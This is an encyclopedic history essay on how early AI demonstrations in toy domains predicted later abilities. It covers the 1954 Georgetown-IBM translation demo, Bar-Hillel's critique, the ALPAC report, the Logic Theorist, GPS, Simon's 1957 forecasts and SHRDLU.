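# How well early successes on small AI problems have predicted later AI capabilities

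## What it means for an early success to predict later ability

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things people use their minds for, such as translating a text, playing chess or proving a theorem. Since the 1950s, its researchers have mostly started by getting a program to solve a simplified version of a hard problem, then tried the full problem. Along the way, somebody usually predicts from the early success that machines will solve the full problem in ten or twenty years. Some of those forecasts failed outright, some came true decades late, and a few underestimated later progress. This track record matters in practice now because governments and AI companies use small artificial tests to judge when a system might become dangerous.

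The demonstrations looked much alike at the time, and what people said about them did not show which would lead to broader abilities. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) collected descriptions of three of them in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. Admirers called IBM's chess computer Deep Blue "the first step of an AI revolution". IBM described its quiz-playing system Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems". GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI, was called a "step toward general intelligence". Deep Blue only ever played chess, while successors to GPT-3 with the same basic design now write software and prove open theorems.

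The same method can fail on complex problems in one period and succeed on them in another. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections. In the 1980s, as Mitchell recounts, they worked on fairly simple examples but did not scale up to complex problems, and the field went into a long slump. Around 2010, with huge datasets, faster chips and better training methods, they did scale up and soon dominated speech recognition, translation and game playing.

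### Terms and questions

A *toy domain* is a deliberately small or simplified problem setting. One example is the reduced board on which a 1956 Los Alamos program played legal but poor chess.

An *early signal* is a success in a toy domain, or on a small benchmark, that someone took as evidence about later, wider ability. For example, the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon concluded from the Los Alamos chess work that machines could now at least beat a beginner. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

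A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, for example, poses questions about short passages of text. By 2021 the best programs had beaten the human score on it, and computers were "getting better than humans at reading", according to one headline. Mitchell objects that programs can score well on many such tests by using shortcuts, which are statistical patterns in the test material that have little to do with reading.

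*Transfer* is good performance on tasks a system was not built, trained or tuned for. A program that does well on the Stanford questions shows transfer if it can also explain a lease. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) claims that correct answers on benchmarks are of no value for inferring general intelligence, because general intelligence is only one of many ways to reach a correct answer. That seems right about a single score. But a forecaster has an easier problem, because they don't need to know what produced the answers as long as somebody changes the tasks and checks whether the answers are still correct.

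Every case in this history can then face the same four questions:

1. Did anyone later solve the full-size task?
2. Did the same method solve it?
3. Did the ability spread to other tasks?
4. How far off was the forecast date?

"The forecast failed" can mean a bad answer to any of these questions, and the differences are large. For example, Simon's chess forecast came true thirty years late, when Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. The method partly carried over, since Deep Blue also searched ahead through possible moves, but it relied far more on raw speed than Simon had in mind. The success did not spread to other abilities at all, as many early researchers had expected it to. They believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior", as two chroniclers of the field later put it.

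Computers now translate routinely, by contrast, but they learned to do it from data, and the hand-written rules of the 1950s contributed little. Someone who predicted in 1954 that computers would eventually translate was right, but wrong if they expected those rules to make it possible. Whether the task or the method matters more depends on the purpose of the prediction. Anyone worried about a dangerous ability mostly needs to know whether and when it will arrive, because the harm is the same whichever method produces it, while anyone funding a particular line of research needs to know whether that research will produce the ability.

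Whether a problem counts as "solved" also depends on how success is measured. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) points out that early translation researchers measured how far a system fell short of 100% accuracy, because they had in mind uses where one wrong sentence could set off a political crisis. Later researchers in effect measured how far a system had risen above 0%. According to the paper, the translation systems of 2017, though successful by the later measure, would "fail miserably" on the old tests.

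### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, named the most common mistake in interpreting early successes. The *first-step fallacy* is to treat a limited early success as proof that the remaining steps to the goal can be taken in the same way. Commenting on a 1966 meeting, Bar-Hillel complained that AI researchers who had got a computer to do something for the first time regarded the rest as a matter of technical skill. He thought the step from not doing something at all to doing it a little was much smaller than the step from there to doing it well.

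The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent early critic of AI, took up the idea and made it harsher. In 2012 he wrote that first-step thinking assumes from the start that the last step will succeed, and that climbing a hill should give nobody any assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on. Mitchell quotes his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared such thinking to crediting the first monkey to climb a tree with progress towards a moon landing.

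Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus made different claims, though writers often treat them as one. Bar-Hillel argued that getting from an early success to the full capability takes longer than it seems. If that is the only problem, forecasts come true late. Dreyfus doubted that the same methods could get there at all. If they can't, more of the same work will never succeed, and any success will come from a different method. The history of AI has examples of both outcomes.

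Some first steps did lead to the goal. In 2021, Mitchell listed GPT-3 under this fallacy, beside Deep Blue, but GPT-3 turned out to be an early version of something far more capable. The hill comparison works because everyone knows that hills don't reach the sky, whereas a researcher in the middle of a project doesn't know whether the goal is the sky or just a higher hill. The fallacy is a good warning against certainty, but it doesn't show that early success is no evidence at all.

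How much evidence it is can be put in figures. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability,

odds after the toy success = odds before × (chance of a toy success if the method will reach the full task ÷ chance of a toy success if it won't).

In an invented example, researchers try 100 methods, of which ten will eventually solve the full-size task and 90 are dead ends. Nine of the ten solve a toy version first. If 54 of the dead ends also solve the toy version, 63 methods pass in total, and each has a one in seven chance of eventually solving the full-size task. If only nine dead ends solve the toy version, the chance is one in two. The two cases differ only in how many dead ends pass the toy test, which is the number hardest to find in the historical record.

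### How far to trust the record

Much of what people believe about old AI forecasts comes from quotations that one author has copied from another. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, read or skimmed several histories of the field, then read many of the predictions in their original context. He found over-optimism between 1956 and about 1973, but less than the best-known quotations imply. For example, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do", but he wrote in the same passage that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that involve handling rough surroundings, some problem solving and some face-to-face service. He may not have been forecasting a machine with the full range of human abilities.

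The most doubtful quotation comes from *Life* magazine. In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Two histories of the field report that Minsky vehemently denied having said it, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said many of its direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the robot as able to roam the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. This evidence doesn't quite settle whether Minsky said it, and Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of Minsky's written rebuttal. Minsky's optimism is better judged by a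 securely sourced prediction in his 1967 book, where he expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Careful readers can form opposite views of the same person. Mitchell lists Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, among the overconfident because he said in 1961 that something close to a science-fiction robot would emerge from the laboratory in 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser read Shannon's comments at a panel discussion that same year, and an article from 1963, and counts him among the cautious. At the panel, Shannon suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer. He probably held both views, so a historian who quotes him only once has to choose which one to show.

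The larger collections are skewed too. Muehlhauser sorted 65 published forecasts of human-level AI and found that 46 came from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. (He gives 29 for the remainder, which must be a slip for 19.) Only three of the forecasts date from between 1971 and 1992. The compilers worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had close ties to the futurists and had created the website that published most of the interviews, so they may simply have collected the forecasts that were easiest for them to find.

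A 1972 survey gives a rough idea of what such a collection misses. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected human-level machine intelligence within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50. By then, at least, the famous optimists were a minority even among specialists. Hardly any early papers contain a forecast, and Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason to write one.

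Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tried to bring some order to this material. They sort predictions into four types:

- timelines and outcomes, which put a date on a milestone
- scenarios, of the form "if this happens, that will follow"
- plans, which claim that a given course of action will reach a given goal
- issues and metastatements, which concern obstacles to AI or the state of the field

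They then ask what supports each prediction: a causal model, a trend extended without a known cause, a comparison with similar cases (the "outside view"), a philosophical argument, expert judgement, or non-expert judgement. Most early signals lead to forecasts that rely on expert judgement and, to a lesser extent, the outside view, a combination that has proved unreliable. In a database of 257 predictions, 95 gave dates for the arrival of AI. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the experts' dates had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27. More than a third of all the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made. The database came from the same institute as the 65 forecasts, so the doubts about selection apply here too.

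Their method also requires the judge to set aside everything that happened after the forecast, because hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as inevitable, makes old forecasters look more foolish than they were. In 1955, the scientists who proposed the Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. They had built computers and had a record of solving hard problems by starting from simple models. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that, given what was known in 1955, this would have looked like the most reliable estimate available. Dreyfus, writing in 1965, was an outsider with no computing background, yet his criticisms held up far better, although he overreached in suggesting that digital computers might be near their limit. An observer in 1965 who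 relied on credentials would have trusted the wrong experts, and credentials may be no better a guide today.

They also distinguish goals that need only "grind", meaning more work and resources of a known kind, from goals that need an insight nobody has had yet. An early success in a toy domain can help predict when a goal will be reached if only grind remains, but it is little help if an insight is missing. Their example of a problem whose solution is impossible to date is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. By 2014 mathematicians had worked on it for a century and a half without learning when a proof would come.

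A forecaster's measured accuracy also depends on who does the scoring. Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers judge 172 statements about 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil published in 1999. Of the volunteers' assessments, 42% were true or weakly true, a respectable result for specific claims made ten years ahead. One review that Kurzweil commissioned counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct.

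The remaining bias is the hardest to correct, because it concerns cases that nobody wrote up. People remember striking successes and failures that came with grand promises, but they forget the modest program that worked, impressed a few colleagues and led to nothing more. In 1966 the computer scientist Fred Tonge named three landmarks of AI so far: a theorem prover by Newell, Shaw and Simon, Arthur Samuel's checkers player, and a pattern recogniser by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler. Most histories still describe the first two but seldom mention the third, and programs less notable than these left even less of a record.

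Including too many notorious failures in the historical record makes early success look worthless as a predictor, while leaving out obscure dead ends makes it look better than it was. The second error can be larger than it seems. Suppose historians forgot 45 of the 54 dead ends that passed the toy test in the invented example. Their books would then list nine toy successes that led to later ability and nine that did not, so a reader would give the next one a one in two chance, when the true chance was one in seven.

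## Machine translation and the first reasoning programs, 1954 to 1966

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian keyed in Russian sentences spelled in Latin letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations. Most newspaper readers had never before read about a computer handling anything but numbers. Leon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute, had persuaded IBM to join the project. His colleague Paul Garvin devised the linguistic rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them. The system had 250 dictionary entries and six rules, and its makers had chosen the more than 60 sentences beforehand.

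### How the Georgetown–IBM program translated

In *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, the historian John Hutchins (2004) explains the coding with a sentence that reporters liked: "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius."

The program looked up each Russian word, splitting some into a stem and an ending with separate entries. Each entry held one or two English equivalents and up to three numerical codes. A code beginning with 1 marked a decision, and its second digit was the number of the rule to use. A code beginning with 2 was a cue for a decision at a neighbouring entry. For example, the stem *ugl-* could mean "coal" or "angle" and carried the code 121, which called for rule 2. Under this rule, the program checked the next entry and chose the first equivalent if it found the code 221, or the second if it found 222. The next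 entry was the ending *-a*, which had the code 222, so the program printed "angle".

| Entry | English options | Codes | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | none | copied it |
| ugl- | coal / angle | 121, 25 | found 222 in the next entry: "angle" |
| -a | of | 131, 222, 25 | found no 23 before it: put "of" in front of "angle" |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | none | copied it |
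| otnoshyenyi- | relation / the relation | 151 | found 25 in the following word: "the relation" |
| -yem | by | 131 | found no 23: put "by" in front |
| dlyin- | length | none | copied it |
| -i | of | 131, 25 | found no 23: put "of" in front |
| dug- | arc | none | copied it |
| -i | of | 131, 25 | found no 23: put "of" in front |
| k | to / for | 121, 23 | found 221 in the next entry: "to" |
| radyius- | radius | 221 | copied it |
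| -u | to / (blank) | 131 | found 23 in *k*: printed nothing, which avoided a second "to" |

The Georgetown-IBM program did translate by following rules. Garvin's *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment of 1954* points out that it could translate any sentence within its narrow specifications, and that its dictionary could grow as long as the existing codes suited the new words. Adding another metal that people obtain from ore, for example, would have been easy.

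The code 221 on "radius" told the program to use the first translation of any rule 2 word that came before it. For the Russian preposition *k*, the first translation was "to" and the second was "for". "Battle" needed the opposite code because another test sentence was "Fighter is prepared for battle". Any sentence that needed "to" before "battle" would therefore have been mistranslated. A second preposition would have used the same codes, so it would have worked only if the nouns that took its first translation were exactly those that took "to" after *k*. There was no room for more codes, because each entry could hold only three. The program never looked beyond the adjacent item or chose among more than two equivalents, although *k* has many possible translations. Each case ending had one fixed preposition, the one that seemed most frequent to Garvin. Where a correct choice would have needed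 a rule that didn't exist, Garvin put the translation that suited the test sentence into the dictionary.

The sentences avoided other difficulties. None had a negative, a question or a subordinate clause, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. The machine could tell "coal" from "angle" by spelling, although newspapers described it as working out the meaning from context. Hutchins notes that these are two separate Russian words, and that their endings differ in the forms shown (*uglya* for coal, *ugla* for angle).

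Most of the sentences were about organic chemistry, like "They obtain iron out of ore". Hutchins judges that the rules had some generality for the chemistry sentences, but that Garvin had written entries and codes specifically to produce the 20 or so sentences on other subjects. Reporters mostly quoted the latter, so the part of the demonstration that most impressed the public was the weakest evidence of what the program could do.

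### Dostert's forecast

Dostert cautioned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other, and he called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk" of electronic translation, after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights. But he also forecast that in five years, perhaps three, translation by computer "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, these words come from IBM's press release, which newspapers copied.

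Dostert also estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. *Electronic Brain Translates Russian* (Chemical and Engineering News, 1954) gives a similar figure, up to 100 rule-tags for scientific and technical literature in general. Dostert's estimate implied that 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary would need only about 17 times as many rules. Nothing in the demonstration supported that ratio, since Garvin had fitted the six rules to sentences he already had, and nobody had measured how many new rules the next thousand words would need.

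Other translation researchers dismissed the demonstration. They disliked research being announced in newspapers, and they suspected that the machine had retrieved whole sentences from its memory. They were wrong about the retrieval but right that the demonstration was weak evidence. It nevertheless attracted a large grant to Georgetown in 1956, formally from the National Science Foundation but in fact from the Central Intelligence Agency. Georgetown hired more than twenty researchers, who studied the 1954 codes for a few months and then abandoned them.

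### The box in the pen

Machine translation occupied the equivalent of about three full-time workers worldwide in 1952 and 200 to 250 by 1958, when it cost about three million dollars a year. These estimates come from Bar-Hillel's *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), written after he had toured most of the American laboratories. He thought early progress had created an illusion, because the many problems researchers had solved quickly were the simplest ones.

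Bar-Hillel's best-known argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. In his example, a child looks for his toy box and finally finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Suppose "pen" can mean only a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. Any reader knows at once that it means the enclosure, because toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens, but that fact is nowhere in the text. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field, had supposed that a machine could settle the meaning of any word by examining enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because of what they already know.

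Bar-Hillel's colleagues first asked why nobody could give the machine this knowledge. He answered that it would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and that the idea was "utterly chimerical". Storing facts was only part of the difficulty, because people also infer facts when they need them. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. In 1960 nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when needed.

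Bar-Hillel also explained why partial success misled people. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English versions if many of its words have two or more translations. If a program settles sixteen words and leaves four with three options each, 81 versions remain. The known methods couldn't settle those last four words, and Bar-Hillel expected them to take many times the effort spent on the rest, even though having so few versions left makes the work look nearly finished.

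Bar-Hillel admitted that he didn't know how often sentences like the one about the pen occur, and he was ready to assume they were rare in some scientific texts. He advised letting machines produce drafts for people to correct. His complaint about first steps, as the previous section explained, was that the remaining distance is longer than it looks. But on translation he went further, calling high-quality translation without human help unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". Bar-Hillel (1962) repeated that the quality of machine translation without human help "will never approach" that of qualified translators.

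### The ALPAC report

In October 1963 the American agencies funding the research asked for an independent review. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, published *Language and Machines* (National Academies, 1966). Its chapter *The Present State of Machine Translation* states that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations, but people had to correct the output, and this took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

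The committee also had figures from a 1965 test of how well people could use uncorrected output. People who read physics papers translated by the Air Force's computer were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The results for earth sciences were similar. The output was therefore usable, though unpleasant to read. The committee printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology, and many of the errors were of the kind Bar-Hillel had described. In the Air Force's version, "cells of different tissues" became "cages of different fabrics", and the system Georgetown had developed turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets".

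The committee compared these samples with eleven sentences from the 1954 demonstration and observed that the older ones were more readable. It called such early translations of simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging". In a statement on future funding, Pierce said more generally that small-scale experiments and "miniature models of language" had "proved seriously deceptive", and that researchers would meet the real problems only when they worked with large grammars, dictionaries and collections of text.

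Hutchins objects that the comparison was invalid because the 1954 system was demonstrated on chosen sentences, while the later systems had to translate whatever text they were given. This is a fair defence of the later systems, which were more capable despite their worse output. But it also supports Pierce's complaint about small experiments, since the quality of the 1954 translations came from the choice of sentences.

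The committee printed a letter from Victor Yngve, who led the machine translation work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Yngve wrote that he was convinced fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but that it needed basic knowledge nobody had, and nobody could say when it would come. His forecast has proved the most accurate of those quoted here. Although the committee did not say that machine translation was impossible, funding shrank. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, found that only a small number of American institutions still had projects in the field.

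Good translation eventually came from programs that learn from examples. In the meantime, rule-based programs remained in use for rough drafts. Around 1990, researchers at IBM began using large collections of existing translations to estimate which words and phrases in one language correspond to which in another. Google used such statistics in the free service it launched in 2006 and began replacing them with neural networks in 2016. These programs accomplished Dostert's full-size task about half a century late, using a different method.

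Bar-Hillel correctly explained why the programs of his day failed, but he was wrong to rule out high-quality machine translation "altogether". Learning from very large amounts of text gave machines much of the background knowledge he thought nobody could supply. In the same 1960 survey, he warned against overestimating statistics but also wrote that machines unable to learn would never consistently translate well.

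### The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

While Georgetown was waiting for its grant, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon were writing a program to prove theorems. They had considered chess and geometry but wanted something simpler. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) says they settled on logic partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derive mathematics from a few axioms. The theorems they chose involve only "not", "or", "and" and "implies".

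In August 1956 the program, the Logic Theorist, produced its first proof. The theorem was that if a statement implies its own denial, the statement is false. It takes three lines:

1. (A or A) implies A. This is an axiom.
2. (not-A or not-A) implies not-A. This puts "not-A" in place of "A".
3. (A implies not-A) implies not-A. This uses the definition of "implies", by which "not-A or B" is the same as "A implies B".

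When no such substitution worked, the program searched backwards from its goal. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. Usually several theorems fitted, and each created a new problem that the program could attack in several ways. It decided what to try first and what to ignore by using rules of thumb, which its creators called *heuristics*. These saved time but didn't guarantee that the program would find a proof.

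The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*. It found a new and better proof of one of them, theorem 2.85, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. In most of the 14 failures, the program ran out of time or memory.

Two years later the logician Hao Wang (1960), in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, showed how little the achievement had required. Wang's program used no heuristics. It found the first logical connective in a formula, such as "or", and removed it by a fixed rule, which left one or two simpler formulas. It repeated this until no connectives remained, then checked whether each result was obviously valid. Every step made the problem smaller, so the procedure always ended in a proof or a disproof. The program proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes, most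 of it spent reading cards and printing. One theorem that had taken the Logic Theorist 12 minutes took about three seconds. Wang used a different computer, an IBM 704, but most of the gain came from the method.

Newell, Shaw and Simon had argued that heuristics were necessary because a mechanical procedure might need thousands of years to prove a single theorem. Wang replied that they had picked a particularly inefficient procedure for the comparison. He granted that the two approaches were basically different, and heuristics could still be useful in areas of mathematics where no efficient procedure exists. But the 52 theorems couldn't show that, because a program without heuristics could prove all of them.

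*Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described the next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS). It was meant to handle many kinds of problems, so it separated the method of search from the subject matter. Its main method was *means-ends analysis*, in which the program compares the present situation with the goal, picks a difference, and finds an action that reduces it. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal.

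The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with discs of different sizes on three pegs, shows how this works. The player has to move the whole pile to another peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The three-disc version can be solved in seven moves. At the start, the biggest difference from the goal is that the largest disc is on the wrong peg. Two smaller discs are on top of it, so moving them to the spare peg becomes the new goal, and that requires moving the smallest one first.

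GPS could tackle several kinds of task, which the Logic Theorist could not. But for each kind, a person first had to describe the possible situations, list the permitted actions and specify which actions reduced which differences. This description takes about a page for a puzzle, but for most other problems, working it out is a large part of solving them. The usual verdict, given in a passage collected by the publisher Taylor & Francis, is that GPS solved simple problems like the Tower of Hanoi but did not scale up because of combinatorial explosion.

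### The arithmetic of combinatorial explosion

*Combinatorial explosion* is growth in the number of possibilities so fast that a search that works on small problems becomes impossible on larger ones. If a program has b choices at each step and a solution takes d steps, the number of different paths is

b × b × … × b (d times) = b^d.

A problem with 3 choices at each of 5 steps has 3^5 = 243 possible paths. A computer that checks a million paths a second, far faster than any machine of the 1950s, could check them all in less than a millisecond. A typical chess position has roughly 30 legal moves. With 30 choices at each of 10 steps, there are about 590 trillion paths (30^10), and the same computer would need almost 19 years to check them.

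Faster computers extend the search only slightly. A computer a thousand times faster would finish the ten-step search in about a week, but in the original 19 years it could look only about two steps further, because each step multiplies the work by 30 and two steps multiply it by 900. If computers double in speed every two years, it takes about twenty years to get the thousandfold speedup that adds those two steps.

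Reducing the number of choices helps far more. A heuristic that cuts 30 options to 3 at each of 10 steps leaves 3^10 = 59,049 paths, which the original computer checks in less than a tenth of a second. This is why heuristics attracted Newell and Simon, and their reasoning was correct. But a heuristic sometimes discards the right option. If it has a one in ten chance of doing so at each step, and only one path is right, the program has a 59% chance of keeping that path over 5 steps, 35% over 10 and 4% over 30.

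This is one reason so many methods pass a toy test and then fail on larger problems. A search through 243 paths will succeed with a good heuristic, a poor one or none, so success at that size is very little evidence that the program's heuristic is good.

### Simon and Newell's four predictions

On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The text, by Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, contains four predictions for the next ten years:

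1. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

Their reasons are in extracts that the economics blog Conversable Economist published in 2020. Simon divided problems into well-structured ones, which people can state explicitly in numbers and solve by known methods, and ill-structured ones, which managers solve by judgement. He said that researchers were now learning how people solve ill-structured problems, and that computers could use the same heuristics. As evidence he cited the Logic Theorist, which he listed alongside a program that learned to tell a letter A from an O, a checkers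 program that played "a pretty fair game", several programs that played chess at a beginner's level, a program that designed small electric motors, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music. He admitted that successful examples were "still very few", and based the ten-year timeline on them and on the speed of progress.

The argument was weakest on the Logic Theorist, its most fully described example. Within a year, Wang had shown that a known kind of procedure could prove the program's theorems quickly, so proving them was much more like solving a well-structured problem than exercising an executive's judgement. The speed of progress was also poor evidence for the predictions, since a new field starts with its easiest problems. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected almost at once. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor*, summarised his view as being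 that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist.

None of the four predictions came true by 1967. The chess prediction came true in 1997, when Deep Blue won. A reasonable date for the theorem prediction is October 1996, when EQP, a program written by Bill McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra, after running for eight days. A forum post from the time, *breakthrough in AI*, places the problem on the fringe between mathematics and logic, so someone who reads the prediction's word "important" strictly could choose a later date. AI systems have since proved theorems that are clearly important.

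The music prediction is harder to judge because Simon and Newell didn't say which critics, or how many. By the 1990s, the composer David Cope's programs were imitating famous composers well enough that some listeners mistook the pieces for the composers' own work. The psychology prediction failed. Computer models became a standard tool for studying memory and reasoning, but most psychological theories are still neither programs nor statements about programs.

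In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called his four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons. He had some grounds for this, since machines had by then done at least two of the four things and arguably three. But they took about forty years instead of ten, so the predictions would have badly misled anyone making plans for 1967.

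## Micro-worlds and expert systems, 1966 to 1989

By the time of the ALPAC report in 1966, it was fairly clear that a machine couldn't translate well without some knowledge of the text's subject. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed to supply such knowledge one small subject at a time. They called their model of each subject a *micro-world*, and it was so simplified that almost every statement about it would be false of the real world.

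### The case for micro-worlds

Minsky and Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, asked the Defense Department's research agency to fund this work. They wrote that AI was already quite advanced by human standards on "toy" problems such as puzzles and games, but that programs hardly approached the competence of a small child on anything that required understanding space, time or people's desires.

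They took their method from physics. An engineer studying a mechanical system starts with what they called a fairy tale, in which every part is perfectly rigid and there is no friction. The equations give the absurd result that the system resists any disturbance infinitely at one frequency. The engineer keeps this result because it shows that the real system has a resonance near that frequency. Adding damping to the model and studying only that range gives two finite resonances close together. If more detail matters, the engineer moves to a third model.

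This works because the engineer knows what the first model left out and where the omission matters. Nobody had a comparable theory of which parts of everyday life a table of toy blocks left out.

Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, also explained why they preferred micro-worlds to general theorem provers. A theorem prover worked passably with a few carefully chosen facts, but came to "an exponential stop" as researchers relaxed the restrictions. One remedy was more power, from faster computers or better general search methods, but they favoured better-organised knowledge about particular subjects. They planned to build several micro-worlds, each a small but complete problem solver, and eventually to "knit them together".

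Researchers analysed children's stories to work out what a larger system would need. In one story, Janet tells Bill that his ball isn't very good and offers him her lollipop for it. A program that treats Janet's remark as true will wrongly record that the ball is bad. Recording only that Janet thinks the ball is bad is also wrong, because she is bargaining. The program has to recognise the bargaining and allow for the possibility that Bill recognises it too. To do so, it needs knowledge of owning, wanting and pretending, and of how children value sweets compared with toys.

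Minsky and Papert insisted that the list of necessary concepts was "only large", though it seemed endless at first. They were convinced that fewer than a million statements could orient a powerful intelligence in the real world. They expected the work to take many person-years and thought nobody could reasonably start until convincing prototypes existed.

### How SHRDLU carried out a command

The most impressive prototype was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970. A person typed commands and questions in English, and a simulated arm on a screen moved blocks and pyramids around a table and into a box. The program usually replied in 10 or 15 seconds.

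Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, explains how SHRDLU handled the command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". English grammar allows two readings. Either the pyramid is already on the block and should go into the box, or the block is in the box and the pyramid should go on top of it. SHRDLU's parser first took "the blue pyramid on the block" as a description of one object. Because "the" implies a particular object, another part of the program searched the stored facts for a blue pyramid on a block before the parser continued. It found none, so the parser went back and took "the blue pyramid" by itself, which left "on the block in the box" as the destination.

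The stored facts were short expressions such as (IS B1 BLOCK), (COLOR-OF B1 RED) and (SUPPORT B1 B2), which meant that object B1 was holding up object B2. Winograd wrote the program's knowledge of how to act as procedures. To clear the top of a block, for example, it checked whether the block supported anything, got rid of whatever it found, and checked again until nothing was left. Procedures could call other procedures. If someone asked for B1 while the arm was holding B2, the program built up a chain of goals:

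1. Grasp B1.
2. To do that, get rid of B2.
3. To do that, put B2 on the table.
4. To do that, put B2 at a particular empty spot.
5. To do that, move the hand there.

The program also used this chain to explain its actions. If someone asked why it had put B2 on the table, it went up one goal and answered "to get rid of it". If they asked "why" again, it went up to the goal of grasping B1.

SHRDLU was a real advance on earlier conversation programs because it had an accurate model of its subject and used that model to interpret each sentence. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the mid-1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by matching patterns. It would answer "I am very lonely" with "How long have you been very lonely?" Winograd (1974) pointed out in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that ELIZA would turn "I am therefore I think" into the same kind of question.

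But the model worked only for that table. SHRDLU could reject the wrong reading of the command because it had a complete list of the objects and their positions, so if it couldn't find a blue pyramid on a block, there wasn't one. Nobody has such a list for a kitchen. The definitions were also specific to the table. "Pick up" meant grasping and lifting when it referred to one object, but "pick up all of your toys" meant packing them into the box. When someone asked whether one pyramid could support another, the program answered that it didn't know, because the scene contained no example and it couldn't inspect its own procedures. When it was then told to stack two pyramids, it tried and failed.

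Minsky and Papert included a long sample conversation with SHRDLU in their 1970 proposal. They warned that the conversation used most of the program's vocabulary and that the program would do worse if the person changed the subject. It couldn't even discuss how the faces and edges of its own blocks were related.

Winograd's 1973 account illustrates the knowledge SHRDLU lacked with the sentence "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." "It" refers to the bottle if the speaker has just asked for the furniture polish, and to the table if the speaker has just asked for the tool box. A listener works this out from what people do with polish and tools, and from what the speaker probably wants. Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen required the same kind of knowledge. Winograd wrote that SHRDLU's rules covered only "the tiniest bit" of it.

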